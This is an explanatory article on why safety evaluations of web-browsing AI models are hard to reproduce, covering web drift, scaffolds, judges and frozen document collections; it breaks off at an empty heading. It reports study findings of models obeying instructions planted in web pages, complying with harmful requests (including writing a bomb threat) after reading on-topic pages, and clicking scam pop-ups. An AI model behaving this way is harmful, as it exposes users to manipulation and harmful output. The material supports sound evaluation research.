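# Reproducibility of Safety Evaluations for AI Models That Read the Live Web

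## What a live-web safety test measures and what repeating it means

A live-web model is a language model that can search the web, fetch pages or operate a browser while it answers a question or carries out a task. A safety evaluation tests how often and how badly a model causes or contributes to harm under stated conditions. When testers evaluate a live-web model, the test items stay as they wrote them, but the model also reads search results and pages controlled by other people, who edit, move, block and delete them.

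Reproducibility matters because developers use the scores to compare a new version of a model with the last one, and outside evaluators check developers' figures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and public bodies, notes in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide does not cover tests of agents or of how models tend to behave, and most live-web safety tests are one or the other. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

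Suppose a test has 400 items, each checking whether a browsing model repeats a false health claim it finds online or obeys an instruction planted in a page to redirect it (known as indirect prompt injection). In March, model A fails 48 items, or 12%. In September, model B fails 76, or 19%. It is hard to tell from these results whether model B is less safe than model A.

### From query to next action

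A language model only writes text. The software around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, gives the model tools, returns their results and limits its steps. A run is one attempt by one model at one test item, in which the model and the scaffold take turns. The model reads the task and writes a search query. The scaffold sends the query to a search provider and adds the results to the model's input. The model picks a result, and the scaffold fetches the page and adds its text to the input. The model then chooses its next action based on everything it has read so far. That action may be another search, another page, a click or a final answer. The stored record of the run is called a transcript.

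*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) documents this loop in unusual detail. It is a capability benchmark that scores how well 16 models research 100 questions on the open web, but a safety test uses the same setup. In one recorded run, the model Qwen3.7-Plus searched for a conference venue in central London with a day-delegate rate for 100 people. The scaffold showed it at most ten results, listing only their titles, addresses and domains, and the conference page of BMA House came ninth. When the model opened the page, the scaffold reported only that it held 10,376 characters of text and 76 links. The model then read the first 3,000 characters, searched the page for the word "delegate", and got four matches, including the headings for delegate rates and room capacities. If the search provider had ranked BMA House two places lower, that search would not have shown it to the model.

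Liu and colleagues also write the loop down as a probability. In words, for a given task and number of steps:

P(run) = P(final answer | whole history) × the product, over all steps, of P(thought and action | history so far) × P(result or page returned | action, state of the web)

The model determines the terms for thoughts, actions and the final answer, while the web determines the term for the returned page. Testers on the live web cannot set that term. They also cannot subtract its effect afterwards, because each returned page becomes part of the history on which the model's next action depends. If a page changes at the third step of a run, an unchanged model may act differently from the fourth step onward.

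### What has to stay fixed

An exact repeat of a live-web test would keep seven things the same: the model version, the scaffold, the prompt, the search provider, the pages, the sampling settings (which control how random the model's word choices are) and the judge. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a run failed.

Several of these can change without the testers doing anything. Providers of hosted models switch a model's public name to a newer version without notice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, therefore ask authors to give the date of their runs, because two papers written six months apart may both name "gpt-4o" and have tested different models. *AgentTell* (2026), a test of what browser agents leak about their users, warns that hosted models may give different outputs even at temperature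 0, the sampling setting that should remove chance.

Scaffolds set many small limits that affect what the model sees. Liu and colleagues allowed 120 steps, ten search results, 5,000 characters per reading and 25 seconds for a server to deliver a page. When the time ran out, the model received an error message instead of the page, so a server that is slow for one afternoon changes the input to the test. The judge also varied between runs, because it was a language model that wrote a new marking scheme each time, 16 for each task. The number of required answers was the same across all 16 schemes for 87 of the 100 tasks, but the number of strict conditions was the same for only one.

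Published papers rarely specify all of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark for programming. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which figure to cite, because the two reports had used different scaffolds and the official scaffold had changed version between them. They scored twelve benchmark papers for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. Four papers on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. One auditor did the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight, but it took little judgement to establish that none of the eight agent papers identified its test environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's exact contents.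 The auditors wanted a digest because a version label can later be moved to different contents, but nobody can compute a digest for the live web.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes repeatability, reproducibility and replicability by who repeats the work and with what setup. Repeatability means that the same team obtains the same measurement, within a stated precision, on the same experimental setup. Reproducibility means that a different team does so on the same setup, which for computational work means using the original team's code and data. Replicability means that a different team does so with a setup it developed independently.

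Other fields define these terms differently, and the ACM itself swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 to match the wider scientific community, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A "Results Replicated" badge on a 2019 paper therefore means what "Results Reproduced" means now. For the US National Academies, reproducibility involves the original data and code, and replicability involves collecting new data by similar methods, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023). *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible with one another.

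The ACM took its definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, though *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) observes that "some leap occurred" on the way. The original metrology definition has features that suit the web. In its vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the measurements are repeated "over a short period of time". A team that runs the 400 items twice in one afternoon comes close to meeting this condition, but a team that waits six months between runs does not, even if it has changed nothing of its own.

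Repeatability and reproducibility are also matters of degree in metrology. JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* is a precision, that is, a statement of how closely repeated measurements agree when locations, operators or measuring systems differ. Nobody should expect model A to fail exactly 48 items again, and the useful question is how far from 48 a repeat tends to land. Either word has meaning only relative to conditions that someone has written down, as *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) stresses, and JCGM accordingly advises stating which conditions changed and which did not, as far as that is practical. (A fourth edition of the vocabulary, which went to a vote between April and July 2026 as ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps both terms.)

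For live-web tests, following that advice matters more than which term is used. If an outside laboratory downloads the authors' original code in September and runs it on the original model, the web, which is part of the operating conditions, will have changed. Read strictly, the ACM definitions have no term for this kind of repeat.

### Four levels of repetition

It is clearer to ask how much of the original test a repeat reuses.

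| Repetition | What stays fixed | What can change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the score | Transcripts and the judge's verdicts | Counting rules, analysis code | Does the reported rate follow from the records? |
| Judging again | Transcripts | Verdicts | Would the same behaviour count as a failure again? |
| Rerunning on stored inputs | Search results and pages | The model's behaviour, then the verdicts | Does the model act this way again when the web stands still? |
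| Rerunning on today's web | Test items, prompt, scaffold | Search results, pages, behaviour, verdicts | How often does the model fail now? |

Recomputing a score is nearly trivial with good records. The analysis code for *AgentTell* returns identical scores and error margins from a given recorded run. But results can differ when the counting rule is unclear. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, took stored outputs from several benchmarks, changed only the rule that turns outputs into a score, and found that scores moved by as much as 20.9 percentage points. The pass rate on MLE-Bench, a capability benchmark for machine-learning engineering, fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of a pass. They also inspected 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported, next to the headline score, how many runs had crashed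 or gone missing.

That omission is serious on the live web, where pages time out. When Liu and colleagues could not open the pages that a model had cited, they marked the answer "unverifiable" and gave it no credit. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 38.5 out of 100 under that rule and would have scored 50.2 if every such answer had counted as correct. The invented test could have the same problem. If 20 of the 352 items that model A passed in March were really runs that broke off at an unreachable page, leaving them out would give a failure rate of 48 of 380, or 12.6%, while counting them as failures would give 68 of 400, or 17%. Stored transcripts let later readers decide again how to count such runs. Readers can also use them to check for things the original testers did not. Masters and colleagues went back to the public records of GAP, a tool-safety test, and found that 20.6% of the responses it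 had certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls.

Judging again introduces the judge's own inconsistency. Reloading an old analysis is easy to mistake for judging again, but it rebuilds the tables without calling the judge. For this reason, *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing transcripts of agent tests, separates stored results, saved responses from the judge, and fresh judgements. Fresh judgements differ modestly in the data from Liu and colleagues. A human reviewer agreed with their automatic judge on 894 of 946 answers (94.5%), and two human reviewers agreed with each other on 93% of a smaller sample. The 52 disagreements between the judge and the reviewer cancelled out in the total, as each marked 498 answers correct. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are stable.

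To isolate the model's behaviour, a repeat must rerun the model on stored inputs. These must include pages that the first run never fetched, because the model may act differently and request them. A copy of the original environment also needs checking, even if it looks faithful. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks copies of AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps that serves as a capability benchmark. Without running the model, the study executes the recorded actions of old runs in a fresh copy and stops at the first output that differs from the record. One of its two set-ups also resets the random-number generator before every action, since a simulation can include chance events.

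Rerunning the test on today's web addresses the question that most readers care about, but the result is the hardest to interpret because everything in the third column of the table can change at once.

LongSearchEval shows how far a careful team gets along this scale. Its appendix describes three routes to reproduction. "Offline re-aggregation" joins the frozen transcripts, marking schemes and verdicts and computes the tables again, which is recomputing in the sense above. "Evaluator re-execution" calls the judge models again, and Liu and colleagues warn that new versions of those models, or chance in how providers serve them, may alter the verdicts. In "live-web re-verification", the judge revisits the pages that the tested model cited and checks the old answer against their current content, but the tested model is not rerun. Suppose a model correctly reported a venue's price in October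 and the venue raised it in November. The verdict may flip from correct to incorrect even though the model's conduct in the transcript is the same.

None of the three routes runs the tested model a second time. Outsiders would struggle to do so on stored inputs, because the team did not release its large store of fetched pages. The transcripts contain the text that the original models read and little else. For the BMA House page, that means the first 3,000 characters and the passages around four matches, so a model that requested more of the page would get nothing. The team kept one run per model and task, and its error margins cover variation between tasks but not between a model's attempts at the same task. The computing time required partly explains this, since collecting the 1,600 runs took 1,037 hours and judging them took 318.

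### Two failure rates

Which kind of repeat to run depends on what the test is meant to measure. It can measure the failure rate on a fixed set of inputs, which is the probability that the model fails when given exactly these search results and pages, averaged over the test items. Or it can measure the failure rate on the web as users encounter it on a given date. This second rate must be reported with its date because the web changes, and it also depends on whether the test items resemble what users ask.

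In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), NIST makes a related distinction for ordinary benchmarks. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the benchmark's questions are only a sample, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A live-web failure rate has the same uncertainty about questions, plus uncertainty about the state of the web.

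A method that works for one of these rates can fail for the other. A developer can use fixed inputs to check whether a new version of a model is more likely than the old one to accept false claims, since both versions read the same pages. But if a false claim about a vaccine spreads in June, pages saved in March won't contain it, so a regulator can't use the fixed-input rate to learn what users are exposed to in July. The live rate can also mislead. If a search provider demotes sites that carry false health claims, a model may fail less often even though it is just as likely to accept false claims when it reads them. Its users are then protected by a ranking that the provider could reverse the next week. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists both comparability and external validity (whether a result holds outside the test) among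 its principles for designing a test. It asks evaluators to keep grading comparable in every case, but lets them decide how strictly to standardise the rest based on the test's purpose.

The 12% and 19% in the invented example are live rates from different months, and they were used to compare the models. Model B may be more easily deceived than model A. But the pages may also have changed between March and September, or the search provider may have begun to rank worse sites higher. The judge may have become stricter, or someone may have raised the scaffold's step limit, so that model B read more pages and encountered more of the planted instructions. Chance also accounts for some of the gap, since neither model would fail the same number of items twice. Nobody can tell from the two totals alone how much of the seven-point difference is due to the model.

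## How changes in the web alter a safety score

Drift is change over time in anything that affects the score other than the model under test. On the web, drift takes seven forms, and each can raise or lower the number of failures. The examples in the table use the invented 400-item test.

| What changes | Fewer failures if | More failures if |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | an editor corrects a false claim | someone plants an instruction in a page |
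| Page layout | the model can't find the form it would have misused | a redesign moves the planted instruction to the top |
| Existence of the page | the page with the false claim comes down | the page that refutes it comes down |
| Search index and ranking | the provider demotes the bad page | the provider promotes it |
| Location and personalisation | the test server's region gets official health sites first | it gets forums first |
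| Blocking of bots | the bad site turns the model away | the reliable site does |
| Network faults | the model gives up before it reaches the bad page | the reliable page times out |

Drift in web content could explain the gap between 12% in March and 19% in September if the content changes fast enough and the model's behavior depends enough on what it reads.

### Page text and lost pages

Archivists use "content drift" for when an address leads to different content than before, and "link rot" for when it no longer leads anywhere. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) measured link rot on pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public store of crawled pages, for each year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, 25% of all the sampled pages had gone, including 38% of those from 2013. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) splits the 25% into 16 percentage points for single pages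 missing from working sites and 9 for pages on sites that had vanished. About 8% of the pages that existed in 2023 had already gone, according to TechSpot's *Nothing lasts forever, not even internet web pages*.

Older samples seem to contain more dead links. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study by Old Dominion University in which 65% of 27.3 million web addresses, dating from 1996 to 2021, were dead in 2023. None of these samples shows how long scam pages or false health pages last, and such pages may well disappear sooner than average.

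Counts of dead links also miss pages that load normally but now concern something else. *Beyond "[at]"* (2026) studied the homepages of 17,712 computer scientists. Of the reachable homepages, 26.0% redirected to another address, and 36.1% of those redirects no longer led to a page about the scholar. About 9% of the reachable homepages (26.0% × 36.1%) therefore loaded without an error but had the wrong content.

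Page text changes little within days but a great deal within years. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared digital fingerprints of the pages that AI search engines cited over nine days and found that most stayed the same. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) reports a 2017 study of references in doctoral theses, which found link rot in 23% and content drift in roughly half.

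Tests usually fall between those two timescales, where the best evidence comes from *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark measures the quality of an agent's work on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio to rent, but not its safety. The judge checks each claim against the current version of the page that the agent cited. Huang and colleagues had the same set of finished answers judged three times, and the mean score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Fresh runs a month apart showed no systematic decline, so the scores fell because the old answers had gone out of date, not because the tasks had become harder. A safety test whose judge looks up cited pages has the same weakness.

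### Page layout

A site can also change its appearance while its content stays the same. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated this effect by building three websites in six versions each, which imitate successive eras of web design. Wiki holds articles from Simple English Wikipedia, News holds Wikinews articles on a site styled after the BBC's, and Shop lists about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The first two versions have, for example, a search box at the foot of the page and long articles without a table of contents. The third and fourth put navigation in consistent places, the fifth adds icons for buttons and pop-up advertisements, and the sixth is minimal on two of the three sites. The data and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks in total. Fixed rules check the answers.

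Success varied most for models that worked from images. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 2.6% of the tasks on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth when given screenshots with labelled page elements. When it read the page's HTML, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. Gemma-3 12B's rate ranged from 7.4% to 14.8% with labelled screenshots. With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B hardly ever succeeded, so the version could make little difference to its score. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

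Training on one design also made text-reading models brittle. After Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned Qwen-3 4B on the first version, it completed 23.0% of the tasks on that version but 9.7% on the fifth. When they trained it on the first five versions, it completed 29.7% on the sixth.

TimeWarp measures task success, so its results do not carry over directly to safety. An agent that cannot operate a redesigned shop also cannot place an order it should refuse. In a test that counts such orders, a confusing redesign would make the agent look safer.

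### Search index and ranking

A model can only read pages that it finds, and search results change much faster than the pages do. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) sent Google 1.4 million queries taken from social media, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. On average, 35.7% of the addresses returned for a query in October appeared again in March, and 33.7% of those returned in March appeared again in September. If search results in the invented test changed at the same rate, about two thirds of those that model A received in March would have been missing when model B ran in September.

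However, high turnover doesn't necessarily change a safety score. Robertson and colleagues rated the quality of the sites from 0 to 1, and the average barely changed, from 0.782 in the first wave to 0.792 in the last. Google had mostly replaced pages with others of similar quality. But an average over 1.4 million queries may not show a change in the few results that contain a planted instruction or, in search-time contamination, the test's answers.

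Some turnover in sources is chance and would occur without any drift. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 consumer questions to four AI search engines every day for about six weeks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of sources two answers shared divided by the number of different sources across both. Overlap between consecutive days averaged 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the product area. When they asked the same questions up to ten times in succession, overlap within 24 hours was about the same, at 0.32 to 0.43. Nearly all of the apparent day-to-day change was therefore variation between requests.

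Ordinary search varies in the same way, though over a longer gap drift becomes visible. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending 100 queries to Google twice. Two nearly simultaneous requests already returned noticeably different results, and two requests a week apart differed more. Over two months, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found an overlap of 45% for Google's ordinary links and 18% for the links in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above them. (If both lists are equally long, an overlap of 45% means that they share about 62% of their links.)

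Whether Google shows a summary changes less over time than which sources the summary cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 17,867 pairs of identical queries from different days, and in 95.92% of pairs the summary was present both times or absent both times.

### Location, blocked bots and network faults

Search results also depend on where a request comes from and what the provider knows about the sender. Researchers try to keep both fixed. Robertson and colleagues sent all their queries from one location, and *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* used logged-out sessions and fixed geographic settings, though it could not rule out personalisation by the provider. Agent tests often run on rented servers, so an agent tested again from a data centre in another country may get different search results, even on the same day. These studies did not measure the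 size of this difference.

Website operators increasingly try to distinguish automated visitors from people. In the homepage study, 2.5% of sites returned a challenge to a plain request that an automated browser then passed, and 8.8% stayed inaccessible for any reason. A few vendors of protection software accounted for most of the barriers, so if one vendor changed its default settings, a test could suddenly lose access to many sites. Academics have little reason to keep visitors away from their homepages, so the rates may be higher for shops and news sites.

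Network faults are easier to study because testers can create them. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts each response, delays or rewrites it according to a script, encrypts it again and passes it on. The script sets the type of fault and when it occurs, for example on every third visit to a page or at random. Neither the agent nor the website needs new code. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then sent an error page, and to simulate a server error, it sent the standard code 500.

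Kara and colleagues ran this on three existing benchmarks with GPT-4o as the model. The figures are rates of task success.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL (copies of popular sites) | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 643 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

How much network errors reduced success depended heavily on the scaffold. When Kara and colleagues added an instruction to refresh the page after an error, success on WebVoyager under network errors rose from 2% to 41%. On WebArena it rose only to 7.1%, and on REAL it did not improve.

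Like TimeWarp's results, these figures measure task success, and a safety score could improve when task success falls. Under network errors, the WebArena agent took about 3 steps per task instead of 12.6 because it soon declared the task infeasible. An agent that stops that early reads fewer pages and has fewer chances to obey a planted instruction.

WAREX can also change the site itself. In an experiment closer to a safety test, its proxy added a pop-up to the REAL sites, promising free bitcoin and linking to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 tasks, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. If a site started showing such a pop-up between two runs of a test, a model could therefore fail on almost every visit in the second run.

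### Changes outside the web

The hosted model, search provider, browser software and judge used in the test can also change, even if every page stays the same.

Commercial systems usually change before anyone can repeat a test on them. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a capability benchmark, tested several AI search products through their public websites. It notes that many of them improve continuously and says that all future results will be dated. Readers can use the dates to see which results they shouldn't compare, but dating the results doesn't make the old versions available again.

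Search providers disclose little about how they select and rank results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) sent all its searches through Tavily, a paid search service for AI agents, which does not disclose its index or ranking model and can update either without notice. *VistaHop* (2026) used another paid service, which supplies Google results but gives no version number for the ranking, so *VistaHop* records each query with its results, their ranks and the time. Switching to a different search product changes the sources more than running the same product again later. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources returned by ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini, and found average overlaps of 0.11 to 0.18, far below the overlap between two runs of the same product.

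Providers also withdraw safety features. Google used to place a banner above some search results to warn that they might be unreliable. Robertson and colleagues saw it on 0.021% of their queries in October 2023, but it stopped appearing in August 2024. Many of the queries that used to trigger it still returned low-quality sites. A browsing model that reads the whole results page would no longer receive the warning that an earlier model received.

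The main issue with browser software is how much delay it tolerates when a page loads. In the WAREX experiments, agents that controlled the browser with Playwright did notably worse once scripts on the page loaded more than five seconds late. The agent that used Selenium, another browser-control tool, did worse only after 30 seconds. The agents worked on different benchmarks, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

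Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used GPT-4o as a judge to rate how far models complied with harmful requests, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate about 800 of the same responses. The two judges agreed on whether a response counted as harmful in 92.1% of cases. At that rate, changing the judge would flip about 32 of the 400 verdicts in the invented test. Flips in both directions would largely cancel out, but if they all went one way, they would exceed the 28 failures that separate model A from model B.

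### How retrieved pages change safety behaviour

Changes in the web can affect a safety score because how safely a model behaves depends on what it reads, as experiments from 2025 and 2026 show. Those experiments tested models older than today's leading ones, so their failure rates are not a guide to how current products behave.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same prompts with no retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with open web search, and counted refusals. On one of two benchmarks of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval and 68% with Wikipedia. With web search it refused 55% in one agent framework and 82% in another, so the choice of framework mattered about as much as the choice of source. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and to 89% or 85% with web search, depending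 on the framework.

Yu and colleagues found that deeper or more accurate retrieval made little difference to safety, and concluded that retrieval itself makes a model less safe, largely regardless of what it retrieves. If they are right, a safety score should change when testers turn on search but not when the pages change.

Nawal and colleagues tested the role of the page more directly. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and stored the pages so that neither search nor page changes could interfere. Eight mid-sized open models answered each request with and without a page, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The share of answers rated 3 or higher rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model first fetched one, and the mean rating rose from 1.80 to 2.66. When the researchers replaced the pages with unrelated ones, the mean fell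 to 1.72, slightly below the mean without a page.

The page matters mainly through its topic, and its attitude matters less than one might expect. Pages that enabled the harmful act led to a mean rating of 2.91, but pages that argued against it still led to 2.25. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat but wrote one when given a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens. Nawal and colleagues think that a page on the subject activates what the model already knows, and they found that the harmful details in such answers often weren't in the page. This may also explain Yu and colleagues' result, since their searches presumably returned pages on the subject of the request at every depth.

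The main experiment was limited because the prompt named the page to fetch, so the model did not choose its own sources. The effect was also much weaker in most commercial models. Pages that argued against the act raised the mean rating by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

In those experiments the user asks for something harmful, whereas *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests harmless questions whose search results include an unreliable page. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, and the search tool appended it to five genuine results. All agents received the same unreliable page for a given case, and the researchers reused stored search results to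 keep the rest of the input nearly constant.

Across 17 models, failure rates ranged from 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could decide when to search, to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, which received the results of a single search. GPT-4.1-mini failed less often when it could search for itself (77.8%), and less often still in a scaffold built for longer research (57.4%), where it could check one source against others. Models also failed more often when the search tool returned fewer results, because the bad page then made up more of what they read. A search provider could therefore raise a model's failure rate by returning fewer results, even if the number of bad pages stayed the same.

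Dong and colleagues also looked at search results they had not tampered with. Of 8,933 top results for typical user questions, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When they asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, its yes-or-no answer changed in 46 cases. That count alone is weak evidence that search made the difference, because answers also change by chance. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, between 9% and 27% of answers to yes-or-no questions changed within five minutes, depending on the search engine, even with randomness set to zero where the engine allowed it. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because Dong and colleagues inspected them and found that the agent had often become more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments.

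### When the offending page comes down

Suppose that in March, 80 of the 400 test items lead model A to a page with a false claim or a planted instruction, and the model fails 40 of them. It also fails 8 of the other 320 items for unrelated reasons, for a total of 48 failures, or 12%. Over the summer, site owners take down the offending pages for 40 of the 80 items. When the testers run the same model again in September, it fails 20 of the 40 items that still lead to an offending page and 9 of the other 360, for a total of 29 failures, or 7.25%.

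The failure rate has two parts:

failure rate = (share of items with an offending page × failure rate on those items) + (share of other items × failure rate on those)

In March this is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.12, and in September it is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.025 = 0.0725. The shares changed because the web did, but the two rates that describe the model stayed the same.

SafeSearch shows the same effect with a real model. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if their baseline agent, built on Qwen3-8B, gave the unsafe answer with the bad page in the search results but not without it. By design, then, removing the page removes the failure even though the model stays the same. They added this filter because a test case that produces no unsafe answer may be unable to produce one.

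When a search provider demotes bad sites, a model's rate of unsafe responses on the live web can fall. The lower rate is accurate for users, but the developer can't credit the model with the improvement.

Sometimes even the live rate is wrong. If a site starts blocking automated visitors, the tester's agent can no longer see the offending page, but a person using an ordinary browser can, and so may an assistant working inside that browser. If the address now redirects to an unrelated page, a check for dead links will miss the change, and the experiment by Nawal and colleagues suggests that harmful compliance will fall to about the level without retrieval. The score then improves for a reason that appears in neither the list of failures nor the list of errors.

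Testers can identify most of these cases from transcripts, which record whether the model received the offending page. They can then report 40 failures out of 80 exposed items in March and 20 out of 40 in September, alongside the overall rates. This comparison can still mislead, because site owners may have removed the crudest pages first and left the most persuasive ones. If no offending page remains, the September run provides no evidence of how the model would respond to one. To find out, testers need a saved copy of the March page to give the model again.

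## Frozen document collections and stored search results

A saved copy of a page is useful only if the model can reach it through its own searches. Testers can arrange this with a frozen collection or a cache. A frozen collection is a fixed set of documents used in place of the web, with a search tool that returns the best matches for any query the model sends. A cache stores earlier search or page requests and the responses they received, so it can answer a request only if someone has already made the same one.

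Suppose model A searched for "does garlic cure flu" in March and model B searches for "garlic influenza clinical trial" in September. A frozen collection returns something for both queries, although the documents may be poor matches. A cache filled during model A's run has no results for model B's query, but it preserves the list that a real search provider returned in March, in its original order. A frozen collection ranks documents by its own method instead.

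### Building BrowseComp-Plus

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *BrowseComp-Plus* how they built a frozen document collection for a capability benchmark. They started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web, and kept about two thirds of the questions.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 |
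| A model proposed supporting pages | 1,142 |
| Every proposed page could be downloaded | 1,005 |
| People confirmed the evidence | 830 |

BrowseComp came without supporting pages. Chen and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to search the live web for evidence. The model had to list each clue in the question, with the address of a page that supported it and the supporting text. For 124 questions, o3 returned nothing usable. The researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download at least one of the pages, sometimes because o3 had invented the address.

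Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the passages together were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. This check removed another 175 questions. When annotators checked samples of each other's work, they agreed on average more than 80% of the time.

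Chen and colleagues added misleading pages to the collection because supporting pages alone would have made searching too easy. To find them, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to a service that supplies Google results, and downloaded up to 100 results for each query. Pages found this way tend to match part of a question without answering it. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents. The average question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76.3 misleading ones.

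### What a fixed search tool revealed

Because the documents were fixed, Chen and colleagues could change only the search tool. They compared several, mainly BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B represents texts as lists of numbers and can match a query to a document that uses different words. The figures are shares of correct answers for models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

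| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Every model did better with Qwen3-Embedding-8B than with BM25, but some gained much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both Claude models and GPT-4.1 with BM25, but scored below all three with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A fixed search tool therefore makes a comparison repeatable, but the ranking may hold only for that tool.

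Searching was the models' main weakness. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly, up from 10.4% with the better search tool. In a safety test, a model that searches poorly could appear safe because it rarely finds the pages that would make it fail.

With a frozen collection, testers can easily check whether a model retrieved the documents that matter, because they know which ones those are. Chen and colleagues automatically measured the share of supporting documents that each model retrieved. GPT-5 retrieved 62% with BM25 and 79% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A safety test could label its offending pages in the same way and report the failure rate among test items in which the model retrieved one.

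The frozen collection was not consistently easier or harder than the web. The conference version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, between its two scores in the table.

Small settings of the tool also matter. It returned five documents per query and, to save money, only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each. For 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one document included the answer. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could also open whole documents. Truncation would be a more serious problem in a safety test, because a model that saw only the opening of a long page would miss an instruction planted at the end.

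Other researchers have kept the same documents but changed how models access them. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B and lets every model open full documents, while *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) also lets an agent search the same files with terminal commands instead of a search index. Two BrowseComp-Plus scores are therefore comparable only if both reports name the same search tool and settings.

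### UniACE's repair of the missing questions

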